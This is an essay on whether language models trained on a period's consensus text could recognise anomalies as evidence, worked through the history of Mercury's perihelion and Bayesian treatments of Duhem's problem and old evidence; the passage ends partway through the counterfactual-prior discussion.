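# Can models trained on consensus data recognize known anomalies as evidence against that consensus?

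## The question, and the case of Mercury's orbit

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The collection reflects the consensus of its period, meaning the theories and background assumptions that most of its writers treated as settled. It also contains anomalies, which are recorded facts that the accepted theory, with its usual supporting assumptions, does not predict. Writers usually add an assumption or adjust a number to make the theory fit an anomaly, which philosophers of science call accommodation. A model trained on such texts therefore learns the theory, the anomaly and the accommodation together. The question is whether it can later count the anomaly as evidence against the theory, or in favour of a rival.

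Human scientists have been in the same position, and Mercury's orbit is a case with unusually good figures. For more than half a century, astronomers knew that the orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravitation allowed. They published the size of the discrepancy, argued about it and built it into their tables. In November 1915, Albert Einstein derived it from a new theory, general relativity, and it became one of the best reasons to believe that theory. Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, has proposed a test based on this episode, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 has to arrive at general relativity.

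### Forty-three arcseconds

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse, and the point of its orbit nearest the Sun is called the perihelion. Under Newton's law, the perihelion would stay fixed if the Sun and Mercury were the only bodies. The other planets also pull on Mercury, which makes the ellipse turn by several hundred arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turned 38 arcseconds a century more than the 527 that the other planets accounted for. His result was hard to dismiss because thirteen years earlier he had used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must lie, and an observer in Berlin had found Neptune within a degree of the spot. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb redid the Mercury calculation in 1882 with six more of the planet's passages across the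 Sun's face, and raised the excess to 43. In Newcomb's full study of 1895, according to *Closing the Loop* by the philosopher of science George E. Smith, the perihelion moved 575.1 arcseconds a century against the stars, of which Newton's theory accounted for 531.7.

Astronomers inferred those 43 arcseconds from other measurements. Mercury's passages across the Sun showed an error in its position that grew by about 8.9 arcseconds a century, and from this they inferred the turning of its elliptical orbit. They also had to subtract some 5,000 arcseconds a century that a slow wobble of the Earth adds to the apparent motion. Smith stresses that the anomaly was what remained after a long Newtonian calculation. A learner that had not absorbed Newtonian theory therefore could not have found this evidence against it.

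Le Verrier proposed the remedy that had worked for Uranus, additional mass, this time inside Mercury's orbit. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) recounts that he at first doubted it was a single planet, since one heavy enough would outshine Mercury and observers should have noticed it during an eclipse. He preferred a ring of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him in person, believed him, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan. It never reappeared, although two astronomers reported unknown objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878. Their positions disagreed, and a rival argued that they had seen ordinary stars. In 1908 cameras on a Pacific island recorded 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun, all of them known, and the director of California's Lick Observatory declared the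 observational question closed.

Another proposed explanation changed the law of gravity rather than the contents of the solar system. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, asked what would follow if gravity weakened with distance slightly faster than the inverse square. If the exponent is 2 + δ, an almost circular orbit turns by about δ/2 of a full circle on every circuit. Mercury makes about 415 circuits a century and a full circle has 1,296,000 arcseconds, so an exponent of 2.00000016 turns its orbit by 415 × 1,296,000 × 0.00000008, or 43 arcseconds a century. But the Moon's orbit also turns, and Smith reports that by 1903 the astronomer Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion precisely enough to rule out an exponent that far from 2.

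The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger revived the hidden-mass explanation, proposing that the mass was spread around the Sun in clouds of small particles, possibly the same dust that produces the faint glow called the zodiacal light. His proposal persuaded Newcomb that Newton's law could be kept. Sheehan and Misch regard it as little more than a way of hiding the problem.

In December 1907 Einstein wrote to a friend that he hoped to explain the motion of Mercury's perihelion, but that the attempt was not working so far. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used a draft of the new theory to calculate it. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had put the Sun's mass ten times too high and the mass enters the formula squared. The corrected answer was 18. They looked for the missing 25 or so in other effects, such as the Sun's rotation, and found nothing. Einstein kept quiet about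 the result and kept the theory. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, call this perfectly rational, since a result that is too small leaves room for other causes. They concede that the later success is somewhat less impressive if missing by more than half had not mattered much. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, adds that Einstein had a more specific reason to keep the theory, because a mistake in a related calculation had convinced him that the draft handled rotation correctly, so he could expect further terms to make up the shortfall.

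He found that mistake in the autumn of 1915 and replaced the draft. On 18 November he presented the new result to the Prussian Academy of Sciences. The formula in his paper, *Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, gives the advance per orbit, in radians, as

ε = 24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²)),

where a is half the long axis of the orbit, T the orbital period, c the speed of light and e the eccentricity, a measure of how stretched the ellipse is. Astronomers already knew every quantity in it, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. For Mercury it comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit and 43 a century, against an unexplained excess that he quoted as 45 ± 5.

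### What the texts of 1911 contained

Someone reading physics and astronomy in 1911 would have found the anomaly openly discussed. Hall's paper opens with a survey of the attempted explanations, which ends with the words "no explanation of this motion remains". *Mercury (Astronomy)*, the entry in that year's *Encyclopædia Britannica*, offers slightly more hope for an explanation based on hidden matter. According to the entry, eclipse photographs had ruled out any body large enough to see, so any remaining group of small bodies would have to be numerous enough to glow after sunset, as the zodiacal light does. But a group in the plane of the Earth's orbit would also shift the line where Mercury's orbit cuts that plane, and Le Verrier had already required that the hidden mass not shift it. Einstein had expressed his hope of 1907 in a private letter.

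The same reader could have opened Newcomb's planetary tables and found no discrepancy. Newcomb's users needed accurate predictions, so he increased the turning of each inner planet's orbit per century by 0.0000000806 times the angle the planet travels around the Sun in that time. He chose the constant to match Mercury. It is half of Hall's change to the exponent, and Newcomb thought at the time that Hall's law might be the physical reason for it. The table below compares what he added with the excess he had measured, both from Smith, and with the values from general relativity.

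| Planet | Measured excess (″ per century) | Newcomb's added term | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.37 | 43.0 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 16.98 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.45 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.55 | about 1 |

On these figures the arbitrary constant does as well as Einstein's theory for three planets and better for Mars, though Newcomb's value for Mars later turned out to be much too large. The size of the misfit was therefore never the only evidence. It also mattered that Einstein's 43 followed from a theory built on other grounds, while Newcomb had picked his number to get the answer. Einstein complained in his popular book *Relativity* that the classical explanations in general had little probability and were "devised solely for this purpose".

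To say that training data "accommodate" an anomaly can thus mean at least three things, and they put a learner in quite different positions.

- **Recorded.** The texts state the fact and leave it unexplained, as Hall's survey does. The learner has the raw material.
- **Explained.** The texts join the fact to a story that protects the theory, such as Vulcan or Seeliger's dust. The learner has the raw material along with a reason to ignore it, and has to judge how good the reason is.
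- **Fitted.** Someone has tuned a flexible model until the misfit disappears, as Newcomb did. A learner that saw only the tables would find Mercury exactly on time. The one trace of trouble would be an odd constant that no theory supplied.

A large collection of period text will usually hold all three at once.

### Four tasks

"Recognizing an anomaly as evidence" is also several jobs, and in Mercury's case different people did them decades apart.

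Le Verrier discovered the misfit using a theory, good data and a great deal of arithmetic. By 1882 nobody serious doubted the result.

Counting the misfit as evidence means letting it change how strongly one believes the theory. Hindsight makes Mercury's anomaly look more decisive than it was at the time. Newcomb listed four discrepancies among the inner planets in 1895. Mercury's perihelion was by far the worst, at 29 times the probable error (the margin within which half of all errors should fall). An unexplained shift in the orbit of Venus was three times the probable error, and the physicist Harold Jeffreys later held it against general relativity, which did not remove it. The Venus discrepancy vanished when another astronomer recalculated the orbit in the early 1950s. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Smith quotes, remarked that no single disagreement between theory and experiment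 "stands up and waves a flag". He thought it took a theory to show which observations had been important.

Deciding which assumption the misfit counts against is harder still. To derive 531.7 arcseconds from Newton's law, an astronomer also has to assume that the Sun is nearly spherical, that the planetary masses are right and that nothing unseen orbits close to the Sun. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. Le Verrier rejected the last of them and proposed an extra planet, while Hall proposed altering the law. Hall was nearer the truth, although his altered law failed. Astronomers still face this kind of choice. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) likens dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, to the extra planet, and dark energy to the altered law.

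Hassabis's test emphasizes inventing the replacement theory, which is also what most people have in mind when they doubt that a machine could have been Einstein. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this doubt explicit in *LLMs can't jump*. He grants that a current model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity and the motion of Mercury from them, but he denies that it could have come up with the assumptions. Part of his argument is that physicists read the anomaly as a sign of Vulcan, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had errors close to zero with Newton's theory and nothing to push it toward a new one.

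That describes 1860 better than 1911, by which time observers had given up on Vulcan. The error was close to zero only relative to the perihelion's total motion, and it was far larger than the uncertainty in the measurements. Zahavy is more convincing about where the new theory came from, since Einstein set out to reconcile gravity with the physics of fields and of relative motion, and used Mercury as a check. But this only concerns how the theory was invented. A learner that could never have come up with Einstein's equations might still recognize, when shown them, that Mercury's 43 arcseconds are evidence for them.

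### Measuring belief, and measuring surprise

Most formal work on evidence represents degrees of belief as probabilities from 0 to 1, called credences. Suppose an astronomer in early 1860 thinks Vulcan is as likely to exist as not, so her credence that it exists is 0.5.

An eclipse is coming. If Vulcan exists, she thinks, observers have a 0.3 chance of missing it; if it does not, they are certain to find nothing. Bayes' theorem relates these numbers to her credence in a hypothesis H, supposing some evidence E:

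P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(E), the overall chance of finding nothing, is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. So her credence in Vulcan, supposing the search fails, is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23.

The calculation so far describes only what she believes before the eclipse. Conditionalization is the rule for updating afterwards. Once she learns that the search failed, and nothing else, 0.23 becomes her actual credence. But if she is already certain of E, then P(E) is 1 and E can no longer raise her credence in anything. The philosopher Clark Glymour pressed this problem in 1980, and Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, illustrates it with Mercury.

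The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. A failed search is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, times more probable if Vulcan doesn't exist than if it does. Three failed searches, if their chances of missing the planet are independent, multiply the odds against Vulcan by about 37 and lower her credence in it from 0.5 to under 0.03.

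Bayes factors also measure how much a theory is penalised for accommodating a result instead of predicting it. Suppose the 5 in Einstein's figure of 45 ± 5 arcseconds is the standard deviation of a bell-shaped error. General relativity predicts an excess of 43, while Newton's theory with no hidden mass predicts none, so the measurement is more than 10¹⁷ times more probable under relativity. If Newton's theory is supplemented with hidden matter that could produce any excess from 0 to 100 with equal probability, the factor drops to about 7. It still favours relativity, which predicts a value close to the measurement, because the hidden-matter theory spreads its probability over the whole range. But a reader with a strong prior belief in Newton's theory could still prefer it after a factor of 7. The strength of the anomaly as evidence therefore depends heavily on how seriously one takes the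 hidden-matter explanation.

None of these quantities appears explicitly in the procedure that trains a language model. Developers give the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the word that actually came next would get a higher probability. It repeats this over the whole collection of text. The program measures the model's error by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose the next word in a sentence about the unexplained motion of Mercury's perihelion is "43". An untrained model might give it a probability of one in a thousand, a surprisal of about 10 bits (with logarithms to base 2). After training on many texts that repeat the figure, the model might give it a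 probability of one half, a surprisal of 1 bit.

This kind of surprisal measures how improbable a sentence is to the model. Newton's theory makes the excess very improbable, but a model trained on the astronomy of 1911 will assign high probability to a sentence reporting it, because astronomers often wrote that sentence. The model could complete the sentence correctly and still treat Newton's law as certain everywhere else. To find out how much the model counts the excess as evidence, an experimenter would have to ask a question that the period's texts do not already answer, such as how far the 43 arcseconds should shift belief between Newton's law and a rival theory that the astronomers who wrote those texts had not seen.

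## Why an anomaly can leave a theory standing

How far the 43 arcseconds should shift someone's belief depends on what else that person believes. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906. Physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need a whole group of hypotheses to derive a prediction. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of the group is false, but the experiment "does not show him the one that must be changed" (quoted in Mayo 1997, *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*). Philosophers use the name "Duhem problem" for the question of which hypothesis to change.

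Suppose a theory T and an auxiliary assumption A together imply that an observation E will not occur, and then E occurs. Then at least one of T and A is false, but it doesn't follow that T is.

When Uranus and later Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits, Le Verrier kept Newton's law and blamed an auxiliary assumption, which led him to predict Neptune and then Vulcan. His reasoning about Mercury was no worse than his reasoning about Uranus, and if anything he had more evidence for it, since the method had already worked once. The difference became clear only when observers searched for the two planets and found Neptune but not Vulcan.

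### How much credence the theory loses

When an observation conflicts with a theory and an auxiliary assumption taken together, a scientist can logically blame either one, but her credences can make one choice much more reasonable than the other. Suppose an astronomer makes an observation that would be impossible if both were true. Beforehand, her credence was 0.95 in the theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption, and she regarded them as independent, so learning whether one was true would not have changed her credence in the other. She gave the observation a probability of 0.05 if at least one of them was false.

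Before the observation, her credence that the theory and the auxiliary are both true is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. She gives 0.38 to the theory being true and the auxiliary false, 0.03 to the reverse, and 0.02 to both being false. The observation rules out the first case. It was equally probable in the other three, so their credences, which total 0.43, keep their proportions. Her new credence in the theory is 0.38 / 0.43, or 0.88, and in the auxiliary 0.03 / 0.43, or 0.07. Although the theory and the auxiliary together ruled out the observation, her credence in the theory has fallen by only seven points. The observation's probability of 0.05 in the other three cases cancels out, so the result would be the same if that probability were one in a million.

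In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this kind of calculation to a real episode, and his *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) restates and extends that work. The Moon slowly gets ahead of where steady motion would put it, by about 10 arcseconds after one century and 40 after two. In 1787 the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this from Newton's theory as an effect of gradual change in the shape of the Earth's orbit, and astronomers celebrated. More than sixty years later John Couch Adams found that Laplace's calculation was incomplete and that the effect came to only about 6 arcseconds. The observations that had supported Newton's theory now counted against it, but astronomers treated the discrepancy as a minor embarrassment.

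Astronomers had been assuming that nothing, such as friction from the tides, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. They used that rotation as their clock, so a slowing Earth would make the Moon appear to speed up. Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer had a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in this assumption. If the assumption was false, he put the probability of an effect of the observed size at 1/20, whichever theory of gravity was true. If the assumption was true and Newton was wrong, he put it at 1/1000, because nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory also predicted no further speeding-up, and most of the others predicted far too much.

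On these figures, the theory's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897 and the auxiliary's from 0.6 to 0.003. Astronomers blamed the auxiliary, and they were right, because tidal friction does slow the Earth. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter, also reports Dorling's figures for the case in which Laplace's calculation had been correct. The theory would then have risen to 0.996 and the auxiliary to 0.964, so the chance that Newton was wrong would have dropped from one in ten to four in a thousand. Dorling concluded that a theory could fail this way many times in a row, succeed only occasionally, and still gain credence on average.

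His later paper reduces the calculation to a short formula. The odds on a hypothesis are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false. Then

new odds on T = old odds on T / (1 + r × old odds on A),

where r compares two ways of getting the anomaly. It is the probability of the anomaly if the theory is false and the auxiliary true, divided by its probability if the auxiliary is false. The formula assumes that once the auxiliary is false, the theory and its rivals explain the anomaly equally well. In the table, the results for r = 1/50 are Dorling's, and the others follow from the same formula.

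| Case | Theory before | Auxiliary before | r | Theory after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The astronomer above | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Dorling's Moon | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| Moon, credences swapped | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Moon, auxiliary almost certain | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Moon, rivals explain it better | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
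| The astronomer, with a rival that predicts the anomaly | 0.95 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

An anomaly can lower the probability of the better supported assumption more. In the case with swapped credences, the auxiliary starts out more probable than the theory, yet its probability still collapses. Dorling concluded that how much each assumption loses depends mostly on how well its alternatives explain the anomaly. He thought this usually made theories in the social sciences more vulnerable to anomalies. Marx, for example, wrongly predicted that workers' living standards would decline, while plenty of other theories had predicted that they would rise.

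The last row shows the same effect in the astronomer's case. Suppose the only alternative she takes seriously is a rival theory that predicts the observation with certainty if the auxiliary is true. The observation is then twenty times more probable than if the auxiliary were false, and her credence in the old theory drops to 0.38, even though the anomaly and her prior credences are the same as before. General relativity played a similar role when it explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

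### Where the numbers come from

Working out r means estimating how probable the anomaly would be if the theory were false, which requires considering alternatives that nobody has thought of. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a way to update the theory's probability without estimating this, for cases in which the observation affects the theory only by showing that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. If the two are independent, the new odds on the theory are the old odds multiplied by the credence that the auxiliary is false. The astronomer's odds were 19 to 1, and 19 × 0.4 gives 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88, as before.

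Strevens's condition amounts to setting r at 1. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this is a much stronger assumption than it looks, and Dorling's example supports their objection. Under that condition, the probability of Newton's theory would have fallen to 0.78, even though the main point of the lunar case was that the anomaly was just as much a problem for the rival theories.

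Mayo makes the more basic objection that Dorling's exercise is a homework problem in which one starts with the verdict that scientists reached and finds credences that would justify it. Exchanging the theory and the auxiliary throughout would make the same arithmetic count against the theory. She also doubts that anyone can say how a nineteenth-century astronomer would have bet on the Moon's motion before learning of it. A credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all other theories combined, including those not yet invented.

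Swapping the two prior credences isn't enough to carry out the reversal, as the table shows. The astronomer would also have to think the observation fifty times more probable if Newton was wrong than if the Earth's rotation was changing, and it is hard to see why anyone in the 1850s would have thought so. But Mayo is right that the calculation takes such judgements as given without checking them. She argues that working scientists do check them. They refuse to blame an auxiliary until they have positive evidence that it is false, and they look for that evidence with tests that don't depend on how much they trust the theory. The eclipse searches for Vulcan fit this description well, because astronomers could use a telescope to settle whether the planet was there without deciding how probable Newton's law was.

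In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.83 rather than the 36 his hypothesis required, and he blamed the measurements. *The Duhem Problem* reports an analysis by the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who gave Prout's hypothesis a prior credence of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6. The chlorine result lowers these to 0.878 and 0.073, so it was reasonable for Prout to keep his hypothesis. But the hypothesis was false, at least as he stated it, because natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with an average weight of about 35.45. *The Duhem Problem* also points out that chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical, so the 0.9 describes English opinion at best. If the prior is 0.7, the hypothesis ends at 0.65 and the measurements at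 0.21, which makes the case for keeping the hypothesis considerably weaker.

### Setting anomalies aside

Dorling was partly answering philosophers who had described the same behaviour less favourably. Thomas Kuhn, in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, called most research "normal science", in which scientists take a shared framework for granted and work on the puzzles within it. They always face some anomalies and leave most of them for later. Their confidence breaks down only when anomalies pile up or when they cannot resolve one at an important point, and even then they keep the framework until they have another to replace it. Karl Popper thought that scientists trained in this way were victims of indoctrination. Kuhn thought the training was useful because people need detailed expectations to notice when something violates them, as astronomers did with Mercury.

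Expectations can also hide an anomaly. Kuhn emphasized a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, most people identified the wrong-coloured cards as ordinary ones without hesitating.

Imre Lakatos tried to define when protecting a theory is legitimate. He argued that scientists agree to protect a "hard core" of claims and change the auxiliary assumptions around it when something goes wrong. A change is progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions succeed. If it only removes the misfit, it is ad hoc. The proposal of Neptune was clearly progressive. The proposal of Vulcan, which also made a prediction observers could check, was not ad hoc, but they failed to find the planet. The test is a weak guide to when to give up a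 theory. According to Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Lakatos conceded that scientists could defend any hard core progressively.

### Facts that nobody called anomalies

In all of this, scientists know they have an anomaly and argue about what to do with it. But in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (*Science*, 1992), Lightman and Gingerich claimed that scientists recognize certain anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. Until then, scientists ignore the anomalous facts or accept them as simply the way things are. Lightman and Gingerich called this "retrorecognition" and gave five examples.

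The clearest example comes from ancient astronomy. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn usually drift eastward against the stars, but each occasionally turns back for a while, only around the time it is opposite the Sun in the sky. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, a planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger one, and it appears to reverse when it reaches the part of the small circle closest to the Earth. Nothing in that geometry involves the Sun, so Ptolemy had to give each planet exactly the right speed to reach the closest point whenever it was opposite the Sun. In Copernicus's system, a planet appears to reverse when the Earth overtakes it, which can only happen when the Earth is between the Sun and the planet.

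Astronomers knew the fact well, and the compilers of the fourteenth-century Alfonsine tables relied on it. But Lightman and Gingerich found no one, not even Copernicus, who had remarked on how odd it was in Ptolemy's system before Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the next generation. Gemma wrote that Ptolemy had merely assumed a "fact-in-itself", while Copernicus had turned it into a "reasoned fact".

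Newton's physics contained a similar assumption. An object's inertial mass determines how strongly it resists being pushed, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The two are equal, which is why heavy and light things fall at the same rate. Newton found this puzzling enough to test with pendulums containing nine materials, from gold to wheat, and in the late nineteenth century the physicist Loránd Eötvös confirmed it to within a few parts in a billion. Nothing in Newton's theory required the two masses to be equal, but physicists did not regard this as a fault. Einstein disagreed. He complained in 1911 that the law had been given no place in the foundations of physics, and he built general relativity around it.

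The fit between the coasts of Africa and South America has been visible since the first decent maps of the Atlantic. Alexander von Humboldt proposed around 1800 that the lands had once been joined, and at least two others argued for it before Alfred Wegener made a detailed case in 1912. Most geologists treated the fit as a curiosity. They changed their minds in the 1960s, after finding magnetic patterns in the sea floor and then a mechanism that could move continents.

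Naturalists who believed that God had designed each species for its surroundings could easily explain well-adapted animals, but Charles Darwin collected cases that were harder to explain this way. Upland geese have webbed feet but rarely go near water. Some cave animals have eyes but are blind. Many ocean islands had no frogs, although frogs that people brought to Madeira, the Azores and Mauritius multiplied until they were a nuisance. According to Lightman and Gingerich, these facts were not recognized as anomalies until natural selection explained them.

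Their last case is from cosmology. Ω is the ratio of the universe's gravitational energy to its energy of expansion. In the Big Bang model, any departure of Ω from 1 grows with time. When Lightman and Gingerich wrote, cosmologists were sure only that Ω lay between 0.1 and 10 (later measurements put it within about one percent of 1). For Ω to fall even in that range today, it must have been within about one part in 10⁵⁹ of 1 in the early universe. Robert Dicke pointed this out in 1969, but few cosmologists worried about it. Many more did after 1981, when Alan Guth proposed that a brief burst of very rapid expansion would have driven Ω close to 1 from any starting value. Charles Misner, who was among those later worried, recalled that in the earlier period he "just couldn't see how to play with those equations".

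Lightman and Gingerich give several reasons for the delay. Some of these facts are hard to spot among thousands of others, people avoid problems they don't know how to solve, and scientists are reluctant to question a framework they have invested in. They don't claim that all anomalies develop this way. When Ernest Rutherford found that some of the particles he fired at atoms bounced back, physicists soon saw that this was evidence against the existing model of the atom.

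Only the planetary case fits the thesis strictly. Newton was puzzled by the two masses, Humboldt saw that the coastlines matched, and Dicke raised the problem of Ω twelve years before Guth solved it. Lightman and Gingerich accept that in those cases they can claim only that most of the profession was unconcerned. They also chose their examples with hindsight. No theory explains why the Sun and the Moon look almost exactly the same size in the sky, and astronomers are content to call it a coincidence, probably rightly. A scientist who treated every unexplained fact as a problem for theory would waste a lot of time. The cosmologist Margaret Geller, whom Lightman and Gingerich quote, objected to the problem of Ω on principle. She argued that there is only one universe, so it makes no sense to ask how probable its starting conditions were.

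Dorling's formula suggests a more charitable explanation than conservatism. If every available theory has to assume a fact, the fact gives no reason to prefer one over another. Once somebody proposes a theory that implies the fact, r becomes large and the fact counts heavily against the old theory. On this view, astronomers before Copernicus weighed their evidence correctly. The formula does less to explain why they never remarked on the coincidence. Remarking on it might have led someone to look for a better theory sooner.

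### Priors and labels in the training text

A language model trained on a period's writing learns not only the theory and the anomaly but also how confidently the writers stated the theory, which auxiliary assumptions they were prepared to doubt and how rarely they took an alternative seriously. If it turned this into credences and updated them correctly, it would usually reach the same conclusion as the writers. A model with the astronomer's credences would still give the theory 0.88 after the anomaly, and one trained on Prout's English admirers would give his hypothesis a higher credence than one trained on the Continental sceptics. A model that keeps the theory may therefore still be able to reason about evidence. An experimenter would learn more by changing the inputs, for instance by describing a rival theory that predicts the anomaly and checking whether the model's credence in the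 old theory drops by roughly the right amount.

A model also learns which facts the writers labelled as problems. A reader searching the texts of 1911 for words such as "discrepancy" and "unexplained" would soon find Mercury, but would be much less likely to find the equality of the two masses, which physicists presented as a well-confirmed law. A statement of that equality would be unsurprising to a model trained on those texts. To see it as an anomaly, the model would have to work out that Newton's theory could have accommodated unequal masses just as easily, and then judge that the equality was more than a coincidence.

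## Why evidence already believed seems to confirm nothing, and the counterfactual reply

Suppose a learner works out that a familiar fact, such as the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, fits a new theory much better than the old one. Its credence in the new theory may still not rise, because under the usual Bayesian rule a fact the learner already believes cannot raise its credence in anything.

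Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, thought the idea that already believed evidence confirms nothing was plainly at odds with how scientists argue. Copernicus supported his theory with observations astronomers had collected over centuries. Newton argued for universal gravitation from two of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which had been established long before. Einstein argued from the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Glymour guesses that without that argument the British would not have sent their 1919 eclipse expedition to measure how far the Sun bends starlight.

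Let E be the old fact and T the new theory. Conditionalization makes a learner certain of whatever she learns, because the probability of E given E is 1. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* identifies this as the feature of the rule that led Glymour to the problem. Once P(E) is 1, E is also certain on the supposition that T is true, so P(E | T) is 1 as well. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T).

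The derivation holds regardless of what T implies about E, so Mercury's motion gives no more support to a theory that predicts it exactly than to a theory about the price of wheat.

Glymour saw that the problem changes very little if nobody is ever completely certain of a measurement. Van Fraassen (1988) later remarked in *The Problem of Old Evidence* that appealing to such uncertainty would be the most effective answer possible, since it would remove the problem altogether. But P(E | T) can be at most 1, so E can multiply the credence in T by at most 1 / P(E). If P(E) is 0.99, that factor is 1.0101, and a theory that starts at 0.1 ends no higher than 0.101. For E to double the credence in T, P(E) has to be 0.5 or lower, and hardly any astronomer of 1915 was that unsure of Mercury's anomaly.

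### A past change of belief, or support now

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "confirms". It can mean that somebody becomes more confident of T when she learns E, or that E gives her a reason to believe T now, regardless of when she learned it. Eells separates the two in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) and finds that some versions of the problem are then fairly harmless.

Astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919, after Einstein had predicted it, and the result raised their credence in general relativity. A physicist today is already certain of the result, so it can't raise her credence again. Eells sees nothing odd in this, because the result already raised her credence when she learned it, and for that reason it still belongs to her evidence for the theory.

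This makes support depend on the order in which people learn things, as Eells shows with an example. Two people start with a credence of 0.5 in a theory. Learning E alone would raise it to 0.7, learning F alone would raise it to 0.9, and learning both would raise it to 0.8. The person who learns E first becomes more confident, so for her E is evidence for the theory. The person who learns F first drops from 0.9 to 0.8 when she learns E, so for her E is evidence against it. They end with the same facts and the same credence, but disagree about whether E supports the theory.

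Eells reports a way around this problem suggested by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It uses one's initial credences to compare the theory's probability given all the evidence with its probability given all the evidence except E. In the example, the probability is 0.8 with E and 0.9 without it, so E counts against the theory regardless of the order in which the evidence was learned. A language model would need a method like this one, because developers usually shuffle the training text, which makes the order in which two facts appear arbitrary.

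Mercury is harder because astronomers knew of the anomaly before general relativity existed, so learning of it could not have raised their confidence in the theory. For such cases, Eells looks for something else scientists learned at the time, a connection between the theory and the fact, as the philosopher Daniel Garber had proposed.

He also holds that a fact gives a theory no support if it inspired the theory and the theorist was trying to explain it, although the theory may still earn credit for its simplicity or for the success of the explanation. By that standard Einstein's motives matter a great deal, and he had been hoping to explain Mercury's orbit since 1907. Rosenkrantz (1983), in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, objects to a similar rule proposed by Lakatos because it would require reading a theorist's mind before assessing the evidence for his theory.

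In 1999 the philosopher David Christensen proposed measuring E's present support for T directly, as the difference between P(T | E) and P(T | not E). Suppose T predicts E with certainty, and a physicist starts with a credence of 0.1 in T and 0.2 in E. Then P(T | E) is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5, and P(T | not E) is 0, so the support is 0.5. Good measurements later raise her credence in E to 0.99, which raises her credence in T to 0.495. Becoming certain of E would now raise her credence in T by only 0.005, but Christensen's difference is still 0.5. The difference is undefined only when P(E) is exactly 1, because calculating P(T | not E) then requires dividing by zero.

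### Taking the evidence out again

A more popular reply asks how much E would raise credence in T for someone who shared the physicist's other beliefs but had not learned E. These imagined credences are counterfactual priors. Howson (1991), in *The 'old evidence' problem*, defended an answer to Glymour against the philosopher Charles Chihara and others, and maintained that their objections "are easily dissolved". The textbook he wrote with Peter Urbach removes Mercury's anomaly from what the physicist knows and works out its probability from the two theories under consideration:

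P(E) = P(E | relativity) × P(relativity) + P(E | Newton) × P(Newton).

Relativity makes the anomaly practically certain. If the physicist's credence is 0.1 in relativity and 0.9 in Newton's theory without hidden matter, and the latter gives the anomaly a probability of 0.001, then the anomaly's overall probability, P(E), is 0.1009. Her credence in relativity given the anomaly is 0.1 / 0.1009, or about 0.99.

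Whether she should now believe relativity to degree 0.99 depends on how she chose the 0.1. She should if she based it on the theory's other merits and ignored Mercury. But if she had Mercury in mind when she chose the number, she would be counting the anomaly twice.

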